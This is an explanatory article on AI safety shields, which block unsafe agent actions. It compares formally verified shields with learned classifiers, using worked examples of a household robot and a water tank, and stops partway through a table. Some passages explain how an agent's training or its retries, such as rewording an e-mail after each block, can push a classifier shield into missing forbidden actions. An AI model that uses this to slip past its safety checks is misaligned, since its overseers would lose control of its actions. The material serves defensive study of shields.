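# Safety shields built from learned classifiers instead of formal specifications

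## What a shield does, and two ways to build one

In artificial intelligence, a shield is a component that checks each of an agent's actions before it takes effect and can block or replace it. The agent may be a robot, a drone, a game-playing program, or a language model that sends e-mail and edits files for a user. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. Researchers in that field first attached shields to ordinary control systems, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extended them to agents that learn by trial and error. To build this kind of shield, an engineer writes down precisely what must never happen and supplies a model of the environment, and an algorithm works out which actions are safe. Many newer shields instead use a classifier, a program that is trained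 on examples or given written instructions to tell harmful actions from harmless ones and that sometimes makes mistakes.

The example here is an invented household robot that tidies the ground floor of a house. Its owner has given it two rules: never enter the stairwell, and never take what belongs to someone else.

### The agent, the environment and the shield between them

At any moment the robot is in some state, which includes its position, whatever its gripper holds and the things lying around it. It chooses an action, such as rolling one step north or picking up a cup. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. The mathematical name for this arrangement is a Markov decision process. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, writes one turn of the loop as

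Sₜ → Aₜ → (Rₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁)

where S stands for the state, A for the action, R for the reward and t for the time step. "Markov" refers to an assumption: the probabilities of the next state and reward depend on the present state and action alone. Anything from the past that still matters therefore has to be part of the state. If a guest left her handbag on a chair this morning and that fact bears on what the robot may do tonight, the state must include it.

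Such an agent improves through reinforcement learning. It tries actions, collects rewards and gradually settles on a policy, a way of choosing actions that brings in as much reward as possible over the long run. If the two rules were taught only by subtracting reward for each breach, the robot would have to fall into the stairwell to learn to avoid it. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) compared learning with and without a shield, using a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid buildings and a second drone, which they modelled as trying to hit it. Collisions reduced the agent's reward. Without a shield, it eventually learned to avoid them, but only after many collisions in training. With a shield, it never collided, and it learned the delivery task in a fraction of the time.

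A shield can enter the loop at two places. A pre-shield works before the choice, by computing the list of permitted actions from which the agent then picks. A post-shield works after the choice: it lets a safe action through unchanged and replaces an unsafe one. (Alshiekh and colleagues used the names "preemptive" and "post-posed" for the two.) Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give compact formulas for both. They start from the risk of an action, meaning the probability that it leads to a breach of the rule even if the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. With s for the state, a for the action and δ for the highest risk the designer accepts,

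pre-shield(s) = all actions a with risk(s, a) ≤ δ

post-shield(s, a) = a if risk(s, a) ≤ δ, and f(s, a) otherwise.

Suppose the robot stands on polished boards one step west of the stairwell, and a move north makes it slide east into the stairwell 4% of the time. Moving east has risk 1, moving north has risk 0.04, and moving west or waiting has risk 0. If the designer sets δ to 0, the pre-shield allows only moving west and waiting. With δ at 0.05, the pre-shield also allows moving north.

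The choice of δ affects learning speed and reward as well as safety. In another simulated delivery task, Könighofer and colleagues added wind that could blow the drone off course, and compared limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 on the probability of a crash within the next 20 steps. Lower limits led to fewer crashes, but the agents with limits above zero learned faster and earned more reward than both the agent without a shield and the agent with a limit of zero, which took a long detour around a building. This is one demonstration in a small grid world, so the numbers should not be given much weight.

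The symbol f in the second formula is the fallback, which is what happens instead of a blocked action. It can be a fixed harmless action, such as braking, or the safest action available. In other systems, it can be a retry, a question to a person or a complete stop. A pre-shield also needs a fallback, because its list of allowed actions can be empty. In that case, Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield permits only the least risky action.

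Designers choose between the two placements mostly on practical grounds. They can add a post-shield to a finished agent without changing the agent. If the agent is still learning, though, replacing its actions interferes with learning, because when the robot chooses east and the shield makes it wait, the reward that follows is for waiting. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield executed. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. A pre-shield avoids this problem but needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and a set of actions small enough to filter. A robot that can move in four directions has such a set, but an assistant that can write any e-mail does not, so it makes more sense to check each e-mail it proposes.

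In either position, a shield should ideally interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only when permitting it would break the safety guarantee. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes minimal interference as part of a shield's purpose, along with restricting or overwriting proposed actions to enforce a requirement.

### One rule for the map, one for examples

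The stairwell rule suits the older method well. Its designer can mark the stairwell on a floor plan cut into cells, and can list for each cell and each move where the robot might end up. The rule then becomes a specification, a precise statement of what must never happen. Researchers often write specifications in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time in which G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not":

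G ¬stairwell

The notation can also express rules about duration, such as Alshiekh and colleagues' rule that a water valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it has opened. Given the floor plan and the formula, an algorithm computes which moves to block in which cells. It looks ahead, so a robot with a heavy load and a long braking distance has to slow down well before the edge. The result is a verified shield, which has a proof that it keeps the robot inside its safe region (the states from which the robot can avoid harm indefinitely). The proof applies only to the model, so if the floor plan omits the cellar stairs, the shield does not protect the robot from them.

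Now the other rule. On paper it looks no harder:

G ¬(take ∧ belongs-to-someone-else)

Here ∧ means "and". The formula is fine, but some part of the system has to determine whether "belongs-to-someone-else" is true of each object, and no floor plan contains that information. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes ownership as a latent attribute, meaning that a robot cannot observe it directly. For example, a child may be typing on a computer that belongs to another member of the family. Earlier robots relied on cues such as who touched an object last, which fail when people lend things to one another. Ownership also changes over time, so *COOL* (2026), a system for household robots, stores no fixed list of owners and instead infers the likely owner from its record of observations each time someone asks.

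*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) uses the example of a robot that collects rubbish to show why a homeowner can't write out permissions for every object by hand. The robot should throw away an empty soda can but keep an unopened one, and keep a cherished photograph. The robot in the paper learned from corrections instead. When a person interrupts it with "Don't, that's Casey's!", it learns that one action on one object is forbidden and who owns the object, and it gains some evidence for a general rule. From a number of forbidden and permitted cases, the system derived logical rules such as "do not throw away what someone owns". A separate learned component estimated who owned new objects from their position, their colour and how recently each person had handled them, so that the rules could be applied to them.

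The newer approach often goes further and trains one classifier to judge the whole action. People label many situations as acceptable or not, and the classifier applies the pattern to situations nobody labelled. A shield whose verdict comes from such a classifier is a learned shield. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, makes the same distinction for an office assistant that sends e-mail and makes payments. A program can check exactly whether today's transfers to one recipient exceed a cap, or whether the user has withdrawn permission, but what Ray calls a fallible judge has to decide whether an e-mail contains personal information.

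Social rules are the clearest case for learning, but learning can also help when the physics is hard to write down. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a shield for continuous control, where actions are quantities such as a steering angle. Its designers trained a function to predict whether the system will stay safe over a fixed number of future steps, instead of having an engineer define the unsafe states by hand.

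### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier usually returns a score, and the shield blocks an action if its score reaches a threshold. Suppose Tan and colleagues' robot is 75 percent sure that a wallet on the table belongs to a woman called Alexis, and someone tells it to throw away everything on the table. The rule against discarding owned things then evaluates to 0.75. If that is above the threshold the user has set, the robot leaves the wallet alone. Otherwise, it throws the wallet away.

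A shield of this kind can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a forbidden action that it lets through, and a false block is a harmless action that it stops. In Ray's notation, with θ for the threshold,

miss rate β(θ) = probability that the score is below θ, given that the action is forbidden

false-block rate α(θ) = probability that the score is at least θ, given that the action is harmless.

The owner of the house has asked the robot to clear the ground floor before dinner and pack a box for the charity shop. A visitor is staying. The robot proposes five actions, and the classifier scores each for how likely it is to involve taking someone else's property.

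| Proposed action | Truth | Score | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the visitor's handbag in the box | forbidden | 0.9 | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Put away the owner's laptop, which the visitor has used all afternoon | harmless | 0.7 | lets through | false block | false block |
| Put the visitor's phone charger in the box | forbidden | 0.5 | miss | blocks | blocks |
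| Hang up the owner's umbrella, left on the visitor's chair | harmless | 0.3 | lets through | lets through | false block |
| Put a drill in the box that a neighbour lent the owner last year | forbidden | 0.2 | miss | miss | blocks |
| Miss rate | | | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| False-block rate | | | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the robot never annoys its owner, but it gives away a charger and a drill. With a threshold of 0.1, nobody loses anything, but nothing gets tidied. With the setting in between, the robot makes one mistake of each kind. No threshold gets all five right, because the laptop scores higher than the charger and the umbrella scores higher than the drill.

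More information might help. If the robot's record included the day the neighbour handed over the drill, the drill's score could rise without raising the umbrella's. Ray shows more generally that, as long as blocking does not change what the agent proposes next, a fixed body of information sets a lowest attainable false-block rate at every miss rate, which no rule or combination of classifiers using that information can beat. Extra information can only lower that limit or leave it unchanged.

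Hashimoto and colleagues had a robot work out who owns what by combining a language model's estimates with the family members' roles and a log of who had used what. The robot asked a person whenever several owners remained plausible. In a simulated home, it scored 0.988 on a measure that counts an answer as correct only if it names exactly the right set of owners. That is impressive, but the robot received the family's roles in advance and could ask for help, and a real house full of visitors would be less orderly.

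Even a small false-block rate can be a nuisance when forbidden actions are rare. Suppose a robot proposes to move 200 objects a day, of which 4 belong to visitors, and its shield has a miss rate of one in four and a false-block rate of 10 percent. The shield will correctly stop about 3 actions and wrongly stop about 20, so nearly nine in ten blocks are mistakes. People who see that many needless alarms tend to stop reading them. This worry also motivates *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a guard for agents that operate office software. It decides whether to execute each action, refuse it or ask the user. The operator sets its threshold, a single number, by hand, so one trained model can serve both cautious and relaxed customers. However, somebody has to find the right setting for each new place, which its developers acknowledge may take some trial and error.

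When the robot gives away the neighbour's drill, the shield has let through an action it should have blocked. The owner would want to know what guarantees are still possible for a robot whose shield sometimes errs. There may be a guaranteed limit on how often it errs, but perhaps only under conditions the house does not meet. When the robot halts in front of the owner's own laptop, no harm is done, but the robot still has to do something next. It could leave the laptop where it is, ask, or propose a slightly different action and have that scored, and these options do not all have the same outcome.

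## What a verified shield proves, and which premises a classifier breaks

The neighbour's drill left the house because the shield gave one wrong verdict. A verified shield gives no wrong verdicts as long as a few conditions hold. The proof is short, and writing it out lets us find the step that fails when a classifier replaces the verified shield.

### Shields before learning agents

Shields began in hardware design. Engineers often cannot prove that a complicated chip always behaves correctly, because it is too large to analyse or contains a bought-in component whose inner workings they cannot see. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed attaching a small extra circuit to the design without changing it. The circuit monitors the design's inputs and outputs, and changes an output only when it would break one of a few critical rules.

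One example is a traffic-light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. It must never show green to both roads, must show red to both when an emergency vehicle approaches, and must show red to both for an interval before passing the green from one road to the other. A small table of corrections is enough to enforce the first two rules, but the third requires the shield to store what the lights showed a moment ago. The same shield works however the controller weighs traffic, time of day and weather, because the shield's construction doesn't depend on the controller's design. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of shielding back to the earlier simplex architecture, in which a dependable controller supervises an unreliable one.

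The traffic-light shield's rules concern the lights, which it controls directly. An agent that learns to run a machine controls only a switch or a motor, and the harm comes from what happens afterward. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore added a model of how the environment responds to each action.

### A water tank, state by state

Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A heater keeps the water warm, at a cost that depends on the water level in a way the agent does not know. The agent controls the inflow valve and tries to learn which levels are cheap. It must never let the tank run dry or overflow, and to spare the valve it must keep each setting for at least three seconds. In temporal logic, with X for "at the next second" and → for "if ... then", the specification is

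G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

The last two lines state the three-second rule, once for closing and once for opening.

In the model, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Either way, 0 to 1 litre flows out each second. So the level changes by 0 to +2 litres a second with the valve open and by −1 to 0 with it closed. The model leaves out the heater, which does not affect safety, and contains no probabilities.

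Alshiekh and colleagues then combine the specification and the model into a two-player game. The agent chooses the valve setting, and the environment chooses how much water flows, within the stated ranges. The agent wins if it never breaks a rule. The game can treat the environment as an opponent because a strategy that beats a hostile environment also works in an indifferent one.

A state of the game consists of the water level, the valve setting, and how many more seconds the valve must keep that setting. Their version has 602 states. A state is dangerous if the environment can force a breach from it whatever the agent does. If the level takes only whole-litre values from 1 to 99, the dangerous states can be found by hand. The method, which Könighofer and colleagues set out for a delivery drone, starts from the harmful states and works backwards until no new dangerous states turn up.

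For overflow, levels of 98 and 99 are dangerous when the valve must stay open for one more second, because the agent cannot close it and the environment can add 2 litres. When the valve must stay open for two more seconds, 96 and 97 are dangerous as well, because the environment can add 2 litres in the first second and bring the level to at least 98 with one second left. Going back another second adds no dangerous states, because the agent can still leave the valve closed at that point. The same reasoning applies at the bottom of the tank with smaller numbers, since the tank loses at most 1 litre a second when the valve is closed.

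| Valve | Has to keep its setting for | Dangerous levels | Safe levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | two more seconds | 96 to 99 | 1 to 95 |
| open | one more second | 98, 99 | 1 to 97 |
| open | free to change | none | 1 to 99 |
| closed | two more seconds | 1, 2 | 3 to 99 |
| closed | one more second | 1 | 2 to 99 |
| closed | free to change | none | 1 to 99 |

Nine of the 594 states in this whole-litre version are dangerous, and the other 585 form the safe region. The shield permits an action only if every state that can follow it lies in that region. Suppose the valve is closed and free to change. At 93 litres, opening it leads to 95 litres at most with two seconds still to go, which is safe. At 94 litres, opening it could lead to 96, so the shield blocks it. At low levels, closing the valve at 4 litres leaves at least 3, which is safe, but closing it at 3 could leave 2, so the shield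 keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same limits, 93 and 4, for their shield, which took less than a second to compute.

### The proof and what follows from it

Call the safe region W. The construction supplies three facts. No state in W is harmful. The starting state s₀ lies in W. And in every state in W the agent has at least one action that keeps it in W whatever the environment does, since otherwise the backward search would have marked the state as dangerous. The shield's rule is

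permitted(s) = all actions a such that every state that can follow s and a lies in W.

The proof is an induction, an argument that hands a property on from each step to the next:

s₀ ∈ W

if sₜ ∈ W and aₜ ∈ permitted(sₜ), then sₜ₊₁ ∈ W

The agent starts in W. Whenever it is in W, it has a permitted action, and by definition every permitted action keeps it in W at the next step. So the agent always stays in W, which contains no harmful state.

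The argument does not depend on how the agent chooses among the permitted actions, so the guarantee covers an untrained agent that acts at random, a well-trained policy, and an agent whose reward favours an empty tank. It holds from the start of training for as long as the agent runs. The agent also never gets stuck, because every state it can reach has a permitted action.

Minimal interference needs a separate argument. If the shield blocks an action, the model allows the environment to force a breach after that action. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an imaginary environment that agrees with the model and with everything the agent has observed so far, and in which that breach has a positive probability whatever the agent does later. A shield that allowed the action could not protect the agent there, so any shield that gives the same guarantee must also block it.

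The shield's interference is minimal relative to its model, and the model can be coarse. If some tap in the house is always running, opening the valve at 94 litres may be harmless, but the shield will still block it. Könighofer and colleagues point out that this worst-case view does not distinguish likely events from very unlikely ones and can be overly cautious.

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields in four simulated settings. A car learning to drive round a block still crashed at the end of its training without a shield, and never crashed with one. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing early without any rescued divers. Scores were about the same with and without the shield. Shielded agents learned to run a water tank well in much less time than unshielded ones. In one of two small grid worlds, only a robot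 that could submit three ranked actions, and that received no penalty for blocked ones, found the best route. The proof already implies that shielded agents will commit no violations, but the trials add some evidence, from small problems, that shielding did not reduce reward much. They also show a limit of the method, since the guarantee covers only the agent and shield together. An agent trained with a post-shield may go on proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

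### What the proof takes for granted

The proof rests on five premises, and the tank has an example of each.

The specification must capture the harm. The formula above covers the water level and the wear on the valve, so a shield built from it will not stop the agent from scalding someone.

The model must cover reality, which means that anything that can happen in the tank must also be possible in the game. It may also include things that never happen, though this makes the shield block some actions needlessly.

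The shield must read the state correctly. If the level gauge sticks at 90, the shield will keep permitting the valve to open.

The permitted set must be exact. An action that belongs in it must be there, and one that does not belong must be absent.

Finally, the agent must not influence the verdict except by choosing which action to propose. The tank's shield looks up a state and an action, "open" or "close", and the agent cannot change the result by proposing "open" in a different way.

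### The same proof with a classifier

Now put a classifier in place of the lookup.

A classifier most visibly breaks the premise that the permitted set is exact, and its two kinds of error damage different guarantees. A miss lets through an action that can lead out of W, so the induction step from time t to time t + 1 fails, and the safety guarantee fails with it. A false block removes a safe action, which leaves the induction intact but ends minimal interference. If false blocks cover every action in some state, the agent is also no longer guaranteed an available action. A classifier that blocked too much but never missed would still keep the agent safe, but testing cannot establish that a classifier never misses. Even if it catches all of a thousand forbidden actions in a test, it may miss the next one.

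The premise that the agent cannot influence the verdict fails in a less obvious way, because a classifier's miss rate depends on which forbidden actions the agent tends to propose. Suppose the household robot's classifier misses 5 percent of attempts to give away a visitor's handbag and 60 percent of attempts to give away a charger. If the robot tries nine handbags for every charger, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 10.5 percent. Now suppose the robot is still learning and earns reward for each item that ends up in the box. The shield stops chargers less often than handbags, so chargers earn reward more often and the robot shifts towards them. With nine chargers for every handbag, the miss rate is 54.5 percent. The classifier has not changed, and the robot does not need a model of the shield for this to happen. Ray's limit on false-block rates does not cover this case.

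Without this premise, the shield no longer guarantees safety regardless of the agent's policy, or during training, because training changes what the agent proposes. An agent that writes text can also change the classifier's score through its wording, if the classifier reads an e-mail the agent wrote or the agent's description of its planned action.

Most classifiers replace the model with a collection of labelled examples. The proof required the game to include everything that can happen, whereas the classifier needs its training examples to resemble the cases it will meet. A mismatch between the two is called distribution shift. For example, a classifier trained on households where people keep their things in their own rooms may do badly during a family reunion. An engineer can at least ask whether the inflow to the tank ever exceeds 2 litres a second, but no question that short would establish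 whether the training examples resemble the reunion.

A classifier that works from a camera image or a paragraph of text also combines reading the state and judging the action in one calculation. The tank's shield takes the water level as an input, so a technician can test the gauge separately. If the classifier wrongly approves an action involving the neighbour's drill, the score alone does not show whether the error was about who owned the drill or about what a robot may do with a borrowed one.

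The specification is the one premise where using a classifier also has a benefit. Without a formula, "safe" means "unlike the examples that people labelled as harmful", so even a flawless induction would prove only that the agent avoids what the labellers would have objected to. This guarantee is vaguer, but it may be closer to what the owner cares about. For a rule like "never take what belongs to someone else", the labels may capture the harm much better than any formula an engineer could write.

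### Misses that can be undone, and misses that cannot

A miss does not always cause harm. Suppose a faulty shield lets the agent open the valve at 94 litres. If the level then rises by at most 1 litre, to no more than 95, the agent is still in the safe region, and a correct shield could take over and restart the induction from there. If the level rises by 2 litres, to 96, the agent has left the safe region because the valve has to stay open for two more seconds. The tank may still avoid overflowing if enough water is drawn off, but neither the agent nor any shield can control that.

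For the household robot the distinction is easier to see. Once the robot has put the visitor's charger into the charity box, it has broken the rule against taking, but the box is still in the hall and the robot can take the charger out again. After the charity's van has driven off, no later verdict will help. If the harm that matters is the permanent loss of the charger, the robot leaves the safe region only when the driver takes the box. Two classifiers that each let through one forbidden action in a hundred can therefore differ greatly in how much damage they allow. If one errs over what goes into the box and the other over what goes into the van, only the second has a serious problem. (How quickly errors of either kind build up over a long run is a separate calculation.)

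Even a classifier that makes no mistakes may fail as a shield if it judges only whether an action is immediately harmful, as many do. Consider one that perfectly predicts whether a breach is possible in the next second. The level is 94, and the valve is closed and free to change. The classifier permits opening it because the level can reach at most 96. The valve must stay open for the next second, when the level may reach 98, which is still safe. In the third second, keeping the valve open could bring the level to 100, and closing it would break the three-second rule. The classifier correctly rejects both actions, so the agent has no permitted action. All the predictions were correct, but the agent should not have opened the valve at 94, two seconds before the classifier predicted any possible breach.

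Cano and colleagues make the same point with a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if it is parked but cannot avoid a crash if it is moving fast. Even perfect knowledge of the current situation is not enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that cannot see the whole state, and gave some of them a state estimator, which uses past observations to work out which states the agent may be in. Agents with only the estimator still made unsafe choices while learning, and only those with a shield explored safely. The researchers explain that an estimator accounts for the history but not the future.

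A designer can instead train a classifier on later outcomes. The result is a safety critic, a learned estimate of the probability that an action will later lead to failure. The receding-horizon shield for continuous control is one example. A critic restores the lookahead, but only as an estimate. Its training requires examples whose outcomes somebody has waited for or simulated, and the unsafe actions it misses still break the induction.

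### Verified shields are conditional too

Defenders of classifiers can fairly reply that verified shields also rest on specifications, models and sensors that people made and may have gotten wrong. If the premises are false, the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees safety. Könighofer and colleagues, who include two of the inventors of shielding, acknowledge in their 2025 review that the guarantees "are always relative to the world model". A shield can ensure that the agent never reaches a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

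A specification may leave out a harm. Cano and colleagues note that engineers usually write rules about states such as positions, and have to add speed and force by hand. A shield that only forbids touching the wall will accept an emergency stop that injures the passengers. They propose a language for rules about change, in which speed is the difference between two successive positions, acceleration is the difference between two speeds, and so on. To enforce a rule about acceleration, the shield has to store the last two positions, and they prove that fewer would not be enough. The language only helps engineers who already know that force matters.

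If the environment does something that the model excludes, the game in Alshiekh and colleagues' original construction moves to what they call a paradise state, in which the agent has won by definition. The algorithm may count these cases as successes because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. So if a faulty water main ever raised the level by 3 litres in one second, a shield built strictly in this way would permit every action from then on.

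Georgescu and colleagues try to repair a shield when its assumptions fail. In their example, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it might cause an explosion. The model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules, and the shield's behaviour is undefined. Their system checks the model's assumptions while the agent runs. When one fails, it pauses the agent, weakens the assumption to fit what happened, and tries to compute a new shield. If no shield can enforce the old rules under the weaker assumption, it weakens the rules too and keeps a readable record of which ones. In the mine, it has to weaken either the flooding rule or the methane rule. In simulations of the pump and of Seaquest, they report perfect compliance and nearly the best possible reward. Still, the repair starts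 only after an assumption has failed, and a repaired shield may protect against less than the original did.

Another weakness is that a shield may rely on probabilities estimated from too few trials. Suppose a robot slides on polished boards 4 percent of the time, but nobody knows this, so we let it try ten times and count the slides. In about two cases out of three it will not slide at all, and a shield that uses the observed frequency will treat the boards as perfectly safe. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single estimate with an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. At 95 percent confidence, the interval runs from 0 to about 31 percent after ten tries without a slide, and from roughly 3 to 5 percent after 1,000 tries with 40 slides.

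The game then gains an adversary who may pick any probability within the intervals, and the shield has to work for the worst pick. The shield starts with a budget, the highest acceptable probability of ever breaking the rule. It lets the agent randomise among actions only in ways that keep the expected remaining budget, under the worst pick, within the current budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows stays within the initial budget as long as the true probabilities lie in the intervals, which they do with the chosen confidence. They also prove that, under some technical conditions, the shield is minimally restrictive for the given intervals. More data narrows the intervals, so the shield blocks less.

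The experiments compared the two approaches in two versions each of three small simulated tasks (media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man), using 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The shields that relied on observed frequencies often fell short of the required safety level with small and moderate samples, although their agents earned good rewards. The robust shields met the safety level throughout. They were cautious when data were scarce, and in one version of Pac-Man no shield could meet the requirement when there were too few samples. The measurements are rough, with 15 test episodes for each of three training runs, but they agree with the theory.

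Even here, the method still depends on one premise about the model. Because no number of trials can show that an event is impossible, the method needs either a list of everything that can happen or a known minimum probability for any event that can. Carr and colleagues' shield has a similar requirement. It doesn't need probabilities, but it can guarantee that the agent avoids the bad states only if the model contains every transition that can really occur.

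The sensors may be wrong, a problem the early experiments avoided. In the Seaquest trials the agent saw only images of the screen, but Alshiekh and colleagues took the shield's inputs, such as depth and oxygen, directly from the simulator, which is rarely possible outside one. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies an aircraft that steers along a taxiway, using a camera and a neural network to estimate its position. A statistical method called conformal prediction turns the network's single estimate into a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a probability the designer chooses. The shield permits an action only if it would be safe from every position in the set. In the case study, this lowered the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with a shield that used the single estimate.

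The method has two drawbacks. If the set is large, there may be no permitted action. The stated probability also assumes that the calibration images resemble the ones the aircraft will encounter, so the verified shield depends on the same assumption about distribution shift.

Both kinds of shield are only as good as their premises, but a verified shield's premises can be much easier to check. The same induction gives a classifier a conditional guarantee, that the agent stays safe if the classifier never lets through an action that can lead out of the safe region. But that premise is about as hard to check as the conclusion, since it concerns every action the agent might ever propose. The premises of the tank's verified shield are a few short statements about pipes and a gauge, which a plumber could check without knowing anything about the agent. A conditional proof is useful to the extent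 that its conditions are easier to check than its conclusion, which makes the proof for the tank very useful.

A verified shield may protect other people's belongings less reliably. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that somebody must supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. They argue that this is unavoidable, since otherwise there is no way to know what to block. The model for the stairwell is a floor plan, but for the visitor's charger the most likely source is a learned estimate of who owns what. A shield computed from that estimate would misread the state wherever the estimate was wrong. It could still look ahead, though, and stop the robot from handing over the box while there was any doubt about its contents.

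## How errors add up, and what statistics can still promise

A miss rate describes one verdict, and the household robot needs thousands of them. Let b be its shield's miss rate, and suppose the robot makes k forbidden proposals over some period. The shield catches any one of them with probability 1 − b. If the verdicts are independent, it catches all k with probability (1 − b)ᵏ, so

probability of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − b)ᵏ

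If a classifier misses 1 percent of forbidden proposals and its misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 100 such proposals is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With a miss rate of 5 percent, the chance reaches 51 percent after only 14 forbidden proposals.

Only forbidden proposals count towards k, so a robot that seldom makes one can work safely for years with a mediocre shield. If the owner worries only about permanent harm, k is smaller still, because it counts handing the charity box to the driver but not putting the charger into the box.

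Independence means that one verdict carries no information about the next, which is rarely true of a classifier. Suppose the robot proposes to give away the neighbour's drill every morning for 100 mornings, in the same circumstances. A classifier that returns the same score for the same input will either block it 100 times or let it through 100 times. The chance of at least one miss is then 1 percent, compared with 63 percent if the verdicts were independent, but in the houses where the classifier misses, every attempt succeeds. The average number of misses is one in both cases.

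If each of k forbidden proposals, taken alone, has a chance b of being missed, the chance of at least one miss is between b and k × b, however the verdicts depend on each other. The upper limit is the sum of the k separate chances. To use this limit to keep the risk at or below 1 percent over 100 forbidden proposals, a designer needs a miss rate of at most one in 10,000.

Even that limit fails when proposals depend on earlier verdicts. An agent that rewords an e-mail after each block is in effect searching for a wording that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier may have a much higher miss rate on the tenth attempt than on the first, and every retry also adds to k.

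False blocks pile up too, even behind a much more accurate shield than the one that checked the robot's 200 objects a day, if danger is rarer. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and its shield has a miss rate of 5 percent and a false-block rate of 0.5 percent:

correct blocks = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false blocks = 9,990 × 0.005 ≈ 50

Consider a shield that checks 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and that misses 5 percent of dangerous actions and blocks 0.5 percent of safe ones. About five in six of its blocks are mistakes, and if its misses are independent, there is still a 40 percent chance that at least one dangerous action gets through. Overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure here, because the shield is right 99.5 percent of the time, while one that never blocked anything would be right 99.9 percent of the time. For half of the blocks to be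 correct, the false-block rate would have to fall below 0.1 percent. Lowering the blocking threshold to catch the last dangerous action raises the false-block rate instead, and each extra half a percentage point adds about 50 needless blocks.

### Limits on single steps

Risk can also build up with a shield that never misjudges anything, if the designer lets it tolerate a little risk at each step. This is often unavoidable because some tasks can't be done with complete safety. One common design compares each action with the safest one available. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield of this type for a two-player version of the computer game Snake. While the snake moved down a corridor, the shield calculated the risk of each turn it could take at the next junction.

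Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, examine the version called a δ-shield, which blocks an action that raises the risk by more than a set factor. (MDPs are Markov decision processes.) With δ between 0 and 1, it permits action a in state s if

δ × risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s

Here δ limits an action's risk relative to that of the safest action, whereas in Pranger and Könighofer's formula it was the highest acceptable risk. When δ is 0.5, the shield permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest one.

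In the house, the three steps of the counterexample become three passes by the stairwell. On each of the first two passes, the robot can take a shortcut with a 10 percent chance of falling in, or a detour with no risk. On the third pass there is no detour, so it has to take the 10 percent risk. The owner accepts a 20 percent risk for the whole trip.

At the first pass, the detour has a risk of 0.10 because the last pass is still ahead. The shortcut has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is less than double the detour's risk, so the shield permits it. At the second pass the numbers are the same, and the shield permits the shortcut again. But a robot that takes both shortcuts falls with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, well over the owner's limit. A shield with a fixed limit of 0.2 on the risk of each action would also permit both shortcuts, since each has a risk of 0.19.

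This calculation computes each risk as if the robot will behave as safely as possible from the next step on, but it doesn't. The gap between the calculated risk and the actual risk grows on longer trips. With 20 shortcuts instead of two, each one still looks less than twice as risky as the detour, but a robot that takes them all faces a risk of 89 percent. To stay within the owner's limit, the shield has to keep a record of the first shortcut and block the second.

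### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

The verified shield for the water tank kept every agent safe and never interfered with an agent that was already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, even one with memory, can do both when the owner sets the acceptable risk strictly between 0 and 1. Their proof is short and uses five states.

A coin toss decides whether the robot starts in the hall or in the kitchen. In each room it chooses between a harmless action and one that is certain to cause harm, and then the run ends. The limit on the probability of harm is 0.5, which is far too high for a real house but makes the arithmetic easy. The robot has four possible plans.

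| Plan | In the hall | In the kitchen | Probability of harm | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmless | harmless | 0 | yes |
| B | harmful | harmless | 0.5 | yes |
| C | harmless | harmful | 0.5 | yes |
| D | harmful | harmful | 1 | no |

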